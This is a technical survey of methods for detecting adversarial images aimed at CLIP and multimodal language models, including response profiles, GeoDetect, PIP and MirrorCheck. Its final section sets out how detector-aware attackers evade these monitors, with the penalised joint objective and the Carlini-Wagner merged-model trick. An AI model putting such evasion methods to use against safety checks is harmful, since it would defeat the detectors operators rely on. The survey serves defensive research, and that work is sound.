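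The features for related prompts come from a graph that links each prompt to those with the most similar text embeddings. The total disagreement across the links is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over linked pairs of prompts and Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a dog" and "a wolf" are linked with a weight of 1 and have similarities of 0.25 and 0.24. The pair adds 0.0001 to E. If an attack lowers the similarity to "a dog" to 0.18 but leaves "a wolf" at 0.24, the pair adds 0.0036, or 36 times as much. Other features record whether the disagreement is concentrated on a few prompts, and how much the scores change when the detector smooths them across the links.

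A small neural network with roughly 52,000 weights turns the 43 features into a suspicion score. Unlike A4D, it trains on both clean and adversarial images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used 70% of the data for training and 15% each for validation and testing.

### Which features matter

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained the detector with some groups of features removed. They did this on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks on a CLIP model whose image encoder was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that reads images in squares of 16 by 16 pixels:

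| Features | Number | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 30 | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| Categories and clean-image comparison | 32 | 95.3% | 76.5% |
| Categories and related prompts | 38 | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| Categories and stability | 32 | 97.8% | 88.3% |
| Categories, related prompts and stability | 40 | 98.6% | 92.2% |
| All | 43 | 98.7% | 92.9% |

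Using all the features instead of categories alone raises the detector's ROC-AUC by only four points, but it reduces the share of attacks missed at a 5% false-positive rate from 26% to 7%.

The two stability features help more than the eight features for related prompts, although they require CLIP to process extra copies of the image. *ATAC* (2025) also uses altered copies, but to correct CLIP's prediction. The comparison with clean images adds little when the other groups are included. The full detector scores 98.7% here and 98.9% in the main results, a difference about as large as the last three features' contribution, so their apparent benefit may be chance.

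### Attacks missing from the training data

In the standard test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate detector for each attack, which assumes the defender knows which attack will be used. In a harder test, they trained the detector only on PGD images and tested it on the other attacks. These included MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to repeated gradient steps, and Flow, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. All the attacks targeted the same CLIP model that supplied the features.

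The next table gives ROC-AUC for the ViT-B/16 version. The "Confidence" baseline uses only the highest class probability from CLIP's softmax, so it doesn't require training a detector.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained on the same attack | CIFAR-10, trained on PGD | CIFAR-10, confidence | Tiny-ImageNet, trained on the same attack | Tiny-ImageNet, trained on PGD | Tiny-ImageNet, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
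| PGD | 98.87% | 98.87% | 89.95% | 98.15% | 98.15% | 99.42% |
| MI-FGSM | 98.58% | 95.07% | 92.59% | 99.77% | 99.50% | 99.88% |
| CW | 99.59% | 90.35% | 70.39% | 99.52% | 98.71% | 99.98% |
| Flow | 99.91% | 96.60% | 94.04% | 99.68% | 96.56% | 99.45% |
| AutoAttack | 99.01% | 97.84% | 94.37% | 99.87% | 99.81% | 99.96% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on PGD examples scores between 90.35% and 97.84% on the other attacks. It does best on AutoAttack, as expected, since AutoAttack includes variants of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran AutoAttack in a fallback mode that takes 20 iterative steps, which makes it an even weaker test of how the detector handles unfamiliar attacks. CW and Flow are more informative because they work differently from PGD. The ROC-AUC for CW falls by nine points on CIFAR-10.

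For most attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the allowed change was 0.04, or about 10/255. That is somewhat more than the usual 8/255 and probably makes detection easier.

### When plain confidence does better

Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that response profiles are a more stable signal than confidence, and the worst results for each support this. Across three datasets, five attacks and three versions of CLIP, the response-profile detectors score at least 91% when trained on the same attack they are tested on, while confidence falls to 58% for CW images from STL-10.

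But confidence does better than the response profiles in six of the fifteen Tiny-ImageNet settings, including four of the five with ViT-B/16, where the differences are small. The differences are larger with ViT-B/32, another version of CLIP, where confidence reaches 99.5% on CW and 97.0% on AutoAttack, compared with 91.7% and 91.0% for the response profiles.

This comparison also favours the response profiles, because their detector was trained on the attack it is tested on, while the confidence score was not trained on any attack. A fairer comparison uses the detector trained on PGD and tests both methods on the other four attacks. The confidence score then does better in eight of twelve settings on Tiny-ImageNet, two of twelve on CIFAR-10 and none on STL-10. A defender who doesn't know the attack should therefore try the confidence score on their own data before building a 43-feature detector.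 Adding the confidence score as a 44th feature would be an easy way to combine the two.

Confidence is an unreliable way to detect attacks because they can raise or lower it. Some adversarial images leave the model with similar confidence in several classes, while others give it higher confidence in the wrong class than it usually has in the right one. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured a related softmax score on attacked CLIP models and found a ROC-AUC of 95.8% on STL-10 but 41.1% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is below chance, which means that attacked images generally scored as more normal than clean ones.

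### GeoDetect: distance from clean embeddings

GeoDetect, the method of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, needs no prompts for detection. It works directly with the embeddings of clean images and assumes that an attacked image will lie unusually far from them. The simplest version takes a random batch of n clean embeddings, finds the k nearest to the new image's embedding z, and averages the distances:

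score(z) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖, over the k nearest clean embeddings zⱼ.

For CLIP, n was 128 and k was 10. As a hypothetical example, if the ten distances average 0.6 for a typical clean image and 0.9 for a new one, the new image is suspicious. Other versions use the Mahalanobis distance, local intrinsic dimensionality (which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance), or an estimate of how densely clean embeddings fill the area around z.

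Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that an attack increases an embedding's average distance from clean embeddings. Clean embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so they lie close to a surface within the embedding space. An attack pushes an embedding off this surface.

The last step does not hold for every surface. If the clean embeddings lay on a circle, for example, its centre would be well off the circle but only one radius from each of them, which is less than the average distance between points on the circle (1.27 radii). The argument therefore needs extra assumptions about the embeddings, such as an approximately Gaussian distribution, and the measurements are better evidence.

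Those measurements cover CLIP and ALBEF, another image-text model, which has an additional network that merges the image and text embeddings. The table gives ROC-AUC on ImageNet for attacks that changed only the image, with a budget of 8/255:

| Score | CLIP, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the merged embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.7% | 98.6% | 51.9% |
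| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.3% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| Density | 98.7% | 96.8% | 66.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6% | 99.9% | 81.4% |

On CLIP, the nearest-neighbour score caught 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, all four scores perfectly separated clean images from attacked ones. However, these attacks were designed to disturb the embedding, which is what GeoDetect measures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks changed the class scores, which an attacker may be able to do by moving the embedding less or in a less unusual way. The CIFAR-10 results of 100% for GeoDetect and 98.87% for response profiles therefore don't show which detector is better.

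When the attack targets ALBEF's merged embedding, the nearest-neighbour score performs close to chance because it uses only the image embedding. The Mahalanobis distance does best, but catching 95% of these attacks would mean flagging 65% of clean images. No single distance is best for both models, so an operator would have to choose one to suit the model and the expected kind of attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared response profiles directly with all four kinds of distance, but only against attackers who knew the detector. Response profiles performed best, though every method did far worse than in the standard tests. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) takes another approach to attacks on CLIP. It also works without a fixed list of classes, and it tries to correct the image's classification after detecting an attack.

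## Detection by questioning a generative model

An operator can ask a generative multimodal model whether a picture contains anything suspicious, instead of setting a threshold on CLIP scores. If a new kind of attack appears, the operator can describe it in the question without retraining anything.

Questioning a generative model suits manipulations that a person could point to, such as an adversarial patch or an oddly drawn road sign. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) notes that most other attacks spread slight changes across the whole image. A model has much less to describe when every pixel changes by at most 8/255 than when a garish square is stuck to a bus shelter.

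### What happens to faint noise

A generative model's software usually resizes an image before the model processes it. Suppose it shrinks an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging 4 by 4 blocks. If a perturbation randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by 8/255, the 16 changes in a block mostly cancel, and their average is typically about 2/255 in size. If all 16 changes have the same sign, the average is still 8/255 in size. Resizing therefore weakens noise computed without regard to it, but an attacker who knows about the resizing can design the noise to allow for it.

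Other processing also disrupts attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that adversarial images remained effective under mild random noise, but stronger noise gradually restored the correct answer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that random changes to the image raised the performance of unprotected models under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models.

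Next, the image encoder divides the picture into squares and turns each into a vector, called an image token. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives 196 tokens. Each square p has 768 colour values, and the first layer computes

e = Wp + b,

so a perturbation δ changes the result by Wδ. This is the kind of weighted sum in which many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Dividing the image into tokens therefore doesn't remove the noise, which can still change the model's answer.

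The model may not be able to report the noise. *Q-Bench+* (2024) found that almost all the models it tested did worse on distortions than on other basic visual properties. The paper suggests that their training data focuses on what pictures show and seldom includes instructions about blur or noise.

Direct tests of whether a prompted model can spot adversarial noise are hard to find. The nearest evidence seems to come from ordinary image damage, and it is discouraging. According to *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025), some multimodal models built to judge image quality named the type of distortion correctly only 9.05% of the time.

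*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a test of the encoders themselves that changed the contrast of 50 photographs in steps. People could see the change from about level 6, but the encoders' vectors for level-10 images were slightly closer to the originals' vectors than those for level-5 images were.

These tests used ordinary distortions, not perturbations designed to change a network's output. A4D's results show that adversarial perturbations measurably shift an image's CLIP vector. A generative model with a similar encoder may therefore receive a usable signal of the perturbation and still not report it when questioned.

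### Looking up known patches

*Don't Lag, RAG*, the system of Kazoom and colleagues, deals with visible patches. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that a program looks up relevant examples and adds them to the model's prompt:

1. To build the database, the program pastes known patches into ordinary photographs at random positions and sizes. It cuts each photograph into a 5-by-5 grid, and CLIP computes a vector for every patch and for every grid cell that overlaps one. The database holds 3,500 pairs of patches and images.
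2. The program cuts a new image into the same grid and compares each cell with the database.
3. If any cells are similar enough to stored entries, the program retrieves the closest patches and some photographs that contain such patches.
4. The prompt presents these as examples of attacks and asks whether the new image has been attacked. The generative model answers "yes" or "no".

The main test used 400 ImageNet photographs, half of them with a patch, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives accuracy on the images used to attack a ResNet-50 classifier, for the smallest and largest patches and different numbers of examples:

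| Model | Small patch, no examples | Small, two | Small, four | Large patch, no examples | Large, two | Large, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 50% | 70% | 85% | 79% | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55% | 82% | 88% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 55% | 83% | 90% | 58% | 88% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 56% | 87% | 93% | 60% | 91% | 99% |

The small patches measured 25 by 25 pixels and the large ones 65 by 65. Without examples, all four models performed close to chance on small patches. On large patches, Qwen2.5-VL-72B did well without examples and gained almost nothing from them, while Gemini 2.0 gained 39 points. In a separate test with up to six examples, the improvement levelled off after four.

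Retrieval without a generative model, which flags any image with a region similar to a stored patch, reached only 59% to 63% on these images. The generative model must therefore correct many of retrieval's mistakes. It can't just output "yes" whenever the prompt contains examples of attacks, because then it would do no better than retrieval alone.

The comparison with older defences is less useful. JPEG compression, for instance, scores about 50% on these images, but it cleans images rather than detecting attacks, so its score is presumably the share of attacked images that ResNet-50 labels correctly after compression. Gemini's 99% can't be the same measure, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't correct any labels, and ResNet-50 labels only 97.5% of clean images correctly.

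### Does the gain come from retrieval?

Kazoom and colleagues also compared prompts. An instruction without examples reached 58%, and a prompt with examples of both patches and attacked photographs reached 98%.

Another prompt, which told the model to look for irregular regions before deciding, reached 91.25%. As printed in the paper, this prompt contains no examples. If the researchers ran it that way, most of the 40 points could come from asking a better question, and retrieval would add less than seven points to that. However, the paper presents this result as a further improvement after adding examples, so the prompt may have included some. The better question is worth trying before retrieval because it doesn't need a database.

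The choice of similarity measure is also harder to interpret than it looks. Cosine similarity gave 98% accuracy and ordinary (Euclidean) distance 89.75%. For two vectors a and b of length 1, however,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2(a · b),

so both measures put the stored patches in exactly the same order. The difference must come from vectors of unequal length or from the choice of threshold. Kazoom and colleagues also write that a threshold near 1.0 would make nearly every image retrieve examples. That is true of a distance but the reverse of how cosine similarity works, so other users should set their own threshold instead of copying the published 0.77.

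A second test used APRICOT, a set of 873 photographs of real printed patches. Gemini 2.0 scored 56% to 63% without examples and 94% to 98% with four. The results for the three other models are exactly 2.00 percentage points apart, in the same order, in all twelve combinations of patch size and number of examples. With 873 photographs, 17 more correct answers would add 1.95 points and 18 would add 2.06, so these figures can't be simple percentages of the 873 photographs. The ImageNet results are safer evidence until someone explains this spacing.

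### Patches missing from the database

A real attacker may use a patch that is not in the database. Kazoom and colleagues argue that the system will still recognise it if its CLIP vector is close enough to a stored one, so they filled the database with square, round, triangular and realistic-looking patches. They do not report testing this by leaving one kind of patch out of the database and then trying to detect it.

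The closest they come to testing unfamiliar patches is with Patch-Fool, an attack designed for vision transformers that isn't among the three sources they list for the database. Gemini 2.0 with four examples scored 94% to 99% on the images for their vision transformer, about the same as for ResNet-50. But they don't say that they kept Patch-Fool patches out of the database, so these patches may not have been unfamiliar.

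They do list a representative database as a requirement, and they show failures on patches that blend into a noisy background. The patches that MAGIC designs to look like abstract art would be a demanding test. Adding a newly identified patch to the database takes no retraining, but the first attack with that patch could still succeed.

### Traffic signs that only a machine believes

In some visible manipulations the whole object is fake, so there is no separate patch to find. In 2024, Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues published an early test of multimodal models on such images, *A First Look At Employing Large Multimodal Models Against Autonomous Vehicle Attacks*. They used the natural denoising diffusion attack, on which MAGIC also builds, to make traffic signs with the wrong shape, colour, text or pattern. A ResNeXt classifier identified one of these signs, which had the word "HI!"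 on it, as a stop sign with 95% confidence.

The team generated 160 images with Adobe Firefly, 40 for each of four German signs: stop, yield, no entry and priority road. Two of the researchers removed images that looked like real signs. The team then kept only the remaining images that ResNeXt classified as a traffic sign with more than 80% confidence. Without giving examples or fine-tuning the multimodal models, they asked them to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each image showed a real-world sign with the usual shape, colour, pattern and text.

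| Model | Fake signs rejected | Real signs judged correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 84.1% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Google Bard | 85.4% | Not tested | |
| LLaVA-7B | 79.8% | 73.0% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-13B | 80.8% | 70.0% | 75.4% |
| ResNeXt | 17.2% | 99.5% | 58.3% |
| MobileNet | 18.7% | 93.5% | 56.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 44.1% | 54.8% | 49.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.1% | 99.0% | 85.0% |

Aldeen and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the multimodal models average 82.5% and the ordinary vision models 37.8%. That comparison is biased against ResNeXt because the researchers selected images that fooled it. It is also odd, given this selection, that ResNeXt still rejected 17.2% of them.

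Including the results on real signs, in the second column, changes the ranking. GPT-4V wrongly rejected about 21% of real signs. VGG16, an older image classifier, rejected fewer fakes but almost no real signs, and it has the best average of all the models. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 14.49% for GPT-4V, which doesn't match the 21% calculated from its results. For ResNeXt, the reported "false-positive rate" of 82.83% equals the share of fake signs it accepted, so the paper seems to use the term for a different error.

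Aldeen and colleagues proposed using the multimodal model as a second check. An ordinary classifier would read the sign, and once the car was within seven metres, the multimodal model would judge whether the sign was genuine. They tested this with a camera pointed at a television screen. GPT-4V had an accuracy of 77.3%, a precision of 35.0% and a recall of 77.8%.

These figures fit a test of 66 images in which GPT-4V found seven of the nine images in the class it was supposed to detect and wrongly assigned 13 others to that class. If the class was fake signs, as the paper's description suggests, about two-thirds of the warnings to the driver would have been false.

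### When training beats prompting

The traffic-sign study shows that an ordinary vision model can compete with a prompted one without training on the attack. Trad and Chehab (2024) tested ordinary vision models with such training in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Prompt-Engineered Large Multimodal Models Versus Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers*.

Their images contained backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that a particular mark, the trigger, later makes the model give a wrong answer. An adversarial example differs because it can work on a normally trained model, but finding a visible trigger is much like finding an adversarial patch.

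The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner of an MNIST digit. The test set had 500 images, half of them with the square. The first prompt said only that malicious actors put triggers in images. The second mentioned a small white square, and the third told the model to check the four corners for one.

| Model | No description | "Small white square" | "Check the four corners" |
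|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 63.0% | 77.2% |
| Moondream2 | 50.0% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| BakLLaVA | 51.6% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| LLaVA | 51.0% | 49.4% | 50.2% |

A vision transformer fine-tuned on the remaining images scored 100%, but it had a large advantage because it had trained on many thousands of images with the same trigger. A few lines of conventional code that check for white pixels in the corners should do about as well, since MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black background.

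None of the prompted models did much better than chance until the prompt described the trigger, and three didn't even then. GPT-4o's first result came from flagging nearly everything. A real defender often won't know what trigger to describe, and a database of examples is supposed to make up for that.

Examples helped much less when the relevant pattern was hard to put into words. Trad and Chehab also had the models sort images from MaleVis, an existing dataset made from malicious program files, into five families. The images look like abstract textures. With one example of each family in the prompt, GPT-4o was right 33.6% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The fine-tuned vision transformer reached 98.0%. If adversarial noise is more like these textures than like a white square, adding examples to a prompt may not help much with detecting it either.

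### PIP: watching the attention, ignoring the answer

A model that can't describe the noise in an image may still process that image differently from a clean one. PIP, short for "patterns of irrelevant probe questions", uses this difference to detect attacks on a generative multimodal model. The version that *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes in most detail detects attacks on InstructBLIP, which condenses each image into 32 tokens for its language model.

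When a language model generates a word, it calculates a weight for each earlier token. This weight, called attention, helps determine how much the token contributes to the result. PIP records the attention on the image tokens while the model answers a question that has nothing to do with the user's request:

1. The defender takes 5,000 clean photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and makes an attacked copy of each. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255, and it aims to change InstructBLIP's written answers.
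2. InstructBLIP gets the same question about all 10,000 images: "Is there a clock?"
3. PIP records the attention on each of the 32 image tokens when the model generates the first word of its answer. The language model has 32 layers, each with several sets of attention weights, and PIP keeps the largest weight in each layer. That gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per image.
4. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, learns to separate the clean images from the attacked ones.
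5. For a new image, InstructBLIP answers the clock question once more, and the classifier examines the attention. Whether the answer is right makes no difference.

Asking the same question every time removes variation caused by differences in users' questions. Yes-or-no questions work best because they produce more regular attention patterns on clean images than, for example, questions about numbers.

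The next table shows how the same detector performed on other attacks and images. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Test images and attack | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, PGD at 2/255 | 38.2% | 1.0% |
| COCO, PGD at 4/255 | 82.8% | 1.0% |
| COCO, PGD at 8/255 | 96.5% | 1.0% |
| COCO, PGD at 16/255 | 98.5% | 1.0% |
| COCO, Carlini-Wagner | 97.8% | 1.0% |
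| ImageNet, PGD at 8/255 | 93.8% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Attack-Bard images | 100.0% | 5.5% |

The detection rate falls sharply for weaker attacks. The paper doesn't report how often a perturbation of 2/255 changed InstructBLIP's answers, so some of the missed images may have been harmless. The Attack-Bard images come from another research team, which had used them to fool commercial models. PIP used no information about how that team made them, but the test included only 200 of these images, plus the 200 originals.

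The false-positive rate is ten times higher on ImageNet than on COCO, the collection that PIP trained on. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 10% on COCO when the attack targets the image encoder instead of the written answer, and they attribute it to the change of attack. The change of attack can't explain this rate if the detector and the clean images stay the same, because false positives come only from clean images. Their results for encoder attacks on COCO and ImageNet are also identical, so one set may be a copy of the other. Unfamiliar photographs are a more likely cause of the false alarms, so a defender should train PIP on clean images similar to those it will process.

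Asking more than one question also helps. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues required alarms on all three of their probe questions, one of which was "Is this in the United States?". This lowered the false-positive rate from 10.0% to 5.7%, but it also lowered the share of attacks caught from 93.8% to 90.3%.

A decision tree using only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90.2% of attacks on COCO and flagged 15% of clean images. With so few numbers, it is easier to see what PIP responds to, but an attacker may also be able to work out which ones to keep normal. Zhang and colleagues report no attack designed to do that.

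PIP needs access to the model's attention weights, which a commercial service that returns only text doesn't provide. The defender also has to train a new classifier for each model, because the number of layers and the attention patterns differ. With a new classifier for each, PIP caught 92% to 98% of attacks on COCO across six other versions of InstructBLIP and BLIP-2.

All these attacks targeted multimodal models. A defender might want to use PIP to protect a separate image classifier, but it is unclear whether an attack on that classifier would disturb InstructBLIP's attention enough for PIP to detect it. The low detection rate at 2/255 suggests that PIP could miss a small disturbance.

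### MirrorCheck: drawing what the model described

Another way to detect faint noise is to examine its effect on the model's output. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu et al., 2024) uses an image generator to create an image from the model's possibly corrupted description of the input, then compares that image with the input.

If x is the input image, t the model's caption and G the image generator, the score is

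S = cos(I(x), I(G(t))),

where I is an image encoder such as CLIP's and cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and an attack makes the model write "a red bus". The generator draws a bus, the encoder finds little similarity between bus and dog, and MirrorCheck flags the photograph because S is below a threshold. It doesn't have to register the noise itself.

Fares and colleagues tried the simpler method of having CLIP compare the image with the caption directly, but its accuracy was only 51% to 62%. The attacker may have made the image resemble the false caption in CLIP's vector space, in which case CLIP would score the false caption as a good match. Comparing two images could fail in the same way if it is done with the encoder that the attacker used. The stronger version of MirrorCheck therefore chooses its generator and encoders at random and adds a little noise to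 the encoders' weights each time.

The tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images for each setting. This table shows a selection of results for the randomised version:

| Model under attack | Attack | MirrorCheck's accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, with queries | 99% | 85% |
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, by transfer | 95% | 84% |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 85% | 85% |
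| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 81% | 87% |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, by transfer | 67% | 85% |

Fares and colleagues say that MirrorCheck consistently outperforms the other methods, but it loses on OpenFlamingo and, by a wide margin, on MiniGPT-4. With ten encoders, BLIP-2's clean images had an average similarity of 0.67 to their redrawn versions, and images from the transfer attack averaged 0.40. For MiniGPT-4, the averages were 0.58 and 0.49, which leaves a much smaller gap in which to set a threshold. The attack may have changed MiniGPT-4's descriptions less often, leaving less for MirrorCheck to detect.

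MirrorCheck also works for an ordinary classifier, using the predicted label as the caption. With a single encoder and the smallest amount of noise, its accuracy was 83% to 86% for DenseNet and 75% to 85% for MobileNet, depending on the attack. A label contains less information than a caption, so the generator may draw a dog on a beach when the photograph shows a dog in a kitchen, which reduces the similarity even though the label is correct.

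The method can't distinguish an attack from a captioning error on a clean image, because both can produce a mismatch. It can also miss an attack that changes the answer to something similar, such as one breed of dog to another. Fares and colleagues tested an attack designed to fool both the model and MirrorCheck, and report at least 98% detection accuracy with seven or more encoders. They used only ten pairs of original and target images, so the result is preliminary.

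### Is a written explanation evidence?

An operator will want to know why a generative model flagged an image as adversarial. The model can generate a convincing explanation, such as "there is an unusual colourful square on the left", but this may not be the actual reason it flagged the image.

A model can reach a correct verdict even when it misreads the image. Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, found that 29% of one leading model's correct answers to visual reasoning questions contained errors of visual perception. They trace such errors partly to unstable representations of details about the size of the encoder's image patches or smaller.

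An explanation can also be wrong because the attack worked. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) includes screenshots in which commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, describe what the attacker intended instead of what the picture shows. The fluency of a description is therefore little evidence of its accuracy. When a model's output reports no manipulation, it may only mean that the model can't detect that type. For example, one of the image-quality models in the study of distortions output "No specific distortion" for a picture damaged by compression.

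Researchers can check a model's explanation of a visible attack because they know what they changed. The mask M gives the exact position of a pasted patch. In a 5-by-5 grid, a model guessing at random would name the cell with the patch 4% of the time, so a model that usually names the right cell must be using information about the patch. Covering that cell should then change the verdict from "yes" to "no", while covering a different cell should leave it at "yes". If the verdict doesn't depend on the region the model named, the explanation is probably a rationalization.

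The traffic signs would allow a similar test, because Aldeen and colleagues recorded whether they had changed a sign's shape, colour, text or pattern. A model that rejects a sign for its colour when only the text was changed has given the right answer for the wrong reason. Aldeen and colleagues credit the models' success to an advanced understanding of context, but they didn't ask the models for reasons, and yes-or-no answers can't show such an understanding.

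Checking explanations of faint noise is harder. The noise covers the whole image, so the model cannot name a specific region, and "the image looks slightly grainy" could describe many clean photographs. Researchers would have to compare how often the model gives this explanation for attacked images and for clean images with random noise of the same size. If the rates are the same, the model has detected noise but not an attack.

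## Attackers who know the detector, and attacks on the multimodal model itself

Most of the detection rates so far are for attacks designed to fool only the target model. These attacks left detectable traces as a side effect. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that fools the target without leaving those traces. The detector is useful against such an attacker only if that search is difficult.

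### The joint objective

Let L be the target model's loss, D the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The attacker wants to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to D(x + δ) < τ and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

PGD enforces the pixel limit by clipping, but it has no such shortcut for the limit on D. A common solution is to turn that limit into a penalty and maximise

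L(x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, D(x + δ) − τ).

While the detector flags the image, each step follows the gradient of L − λD. When the detector's score D is below the threshold τ, the penalty λD is dropped and the attack works only against the target model. The attacker tries several values of λ, because the detector flags the finished image if λ is too small, and the image doesn't fool the target model if λ is too large.

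ROC-AUC is misleading when the attacker knows the detector, because the attacker only has to get below the detection threshold. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of clean images and an attacker brings every adversarial image to just below it. Each adversarial image scores higher than about 95% of clean ones, so the ROC-AUC is about 95%, but the detector catches none of them. A more useful measure is the share of images that fool the target and pass the detector at a stated false-positive rate.

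### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its owner trained it, but not its weights. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the weights.

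Even against a zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their inventors believed. With perfect knowledge, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten was a separate network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST digits, it was 98% accurate when the attacker ignored it. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one model with eleven classes. The first ten scores are the classifier's own scores Z₁ to Z₁₀, and the eleventh stands for an alarm:

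G₁₁(x) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x),

where the detector's raw score Z_D is positive for suspicious images. If the highest digit score is 4 and Z_D is 0.5, the alarm scores 6 and wins. If Z_D is −0.5, the alarm scores 2 and the digit wins. An ordinary targeted attack on this merged model looks for an image in which the wrong digit outscores everything else, including the alarm.

The attack succeeded every time. The detector had a small effect, raising the average distance between the original and adversarial images from 2.05 to 2.31, or about 13%. On CIFAR-10 the increase was less than 5%.

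The formula for G₁₁ uses raw scores because probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude. No single weight can then balance them against the size of the perturbation, and the search fails even if the detector is weak. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a defence look much more robust than it was. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence for a detector unless the detector's inventors tried hard to make the attack work.

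An attacker with limited knowledge of the detector trains a copy of it on similar data, attacks the copy, and hopes that the resulting images also fool the original. Detectors built on CLIP make this easier because anyone can download CLIP's weights.

### Which detectors have faced an informed attacker

| Detector | Attacker's knowledge in the hardest test | Result when the attacker ignores the detector | Result in the hardest test |
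|---|---|---|---|
| Response profiles, CIFAR-10 | Knows the detector | ROC-AUC 98.87% to 99.91% | ROC-AUC 76.9% to 82.4% |
| Multi-Shield, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | Knows the classifier, CLIP's weights and the prompts | 91.8% labelled correctly or rejected | 20.4% labelled correctly or rejected |
| Deep neural rejection, same classifier | Knows the detector | 96.1% labelled correctly or rejected | 0.0% |
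| MirrorCheck | Targets the model and the detector together | Up to 99% accuracy | At least 98% with seven or more encoders, but on only ten image pairs |
| A4D | Attacks the classifier only | Average ROC-AUC 85.0% to 93.3% | No informed attack |
| Don't Lag, RAG | Attacks the classifier only | Up to 99% accuracy | No informed attack |
| PIP | Attacks multimodal models without regard to PIP | 96.5% of standard attacks caught | No informed attack |

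The measures differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank all the detectors. Deep neural rejection and Multi-Shield do share a measure, and deep neural rejection was ahead in the standard test but fell to zero in the adaptive one. Anyone choosing between the two from the standard test alone would have picked the wrong detector.

### Response profiles under a detector-aware attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their detector with four that measure distances or densities among embeddings. The attacker optimised against each detector separately. The table shows ROC-AUC, with the highest of the four rivals' scores for each attack:

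| Dataset and attack | Response profiles, standard test | Response profiles, detector-aware | Best rival, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 98.87% | 82.4% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 99.59% | 78.6% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 99.91% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| STL-10, PGD | 98.02% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| STL-10, CW | 98.23% | 81.4% | 76.2% |
| STL-10, Flow | 99.48% | 84.1% | 71.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with PGD, the chance that the detector scores a random clean image as more suspicious than a random attacked one rises from about one in 88 to more than one in six when the attack takes the detector into account. The size of this increase is only indicative, because the detector-aware comparison also had its own protocol and sample budgets and used a particular variant of the CLIP encoder.

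The paper also doesn't specify the joint objective, the perturbation budget in this test or how many of the images still fooled CLIP. An attacker who puts too much weight on evading the detector produces images that look clean because they are nearly harmless. A better attack could therefore lower these figures further.

One of the detector's features may also have hindered the attack. To compute it, the detector compares an image with clean images in the image's two strongest categories. The categories have nearly equal shares, so a tiny change can swap two of them in the ranking and make the feature jump to a different value. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, just as it doesn't reflect the abrupt changes in k-winners-take-all. An attack that needs no gradients would show whether gradient masking accounts for part of the detector's score.

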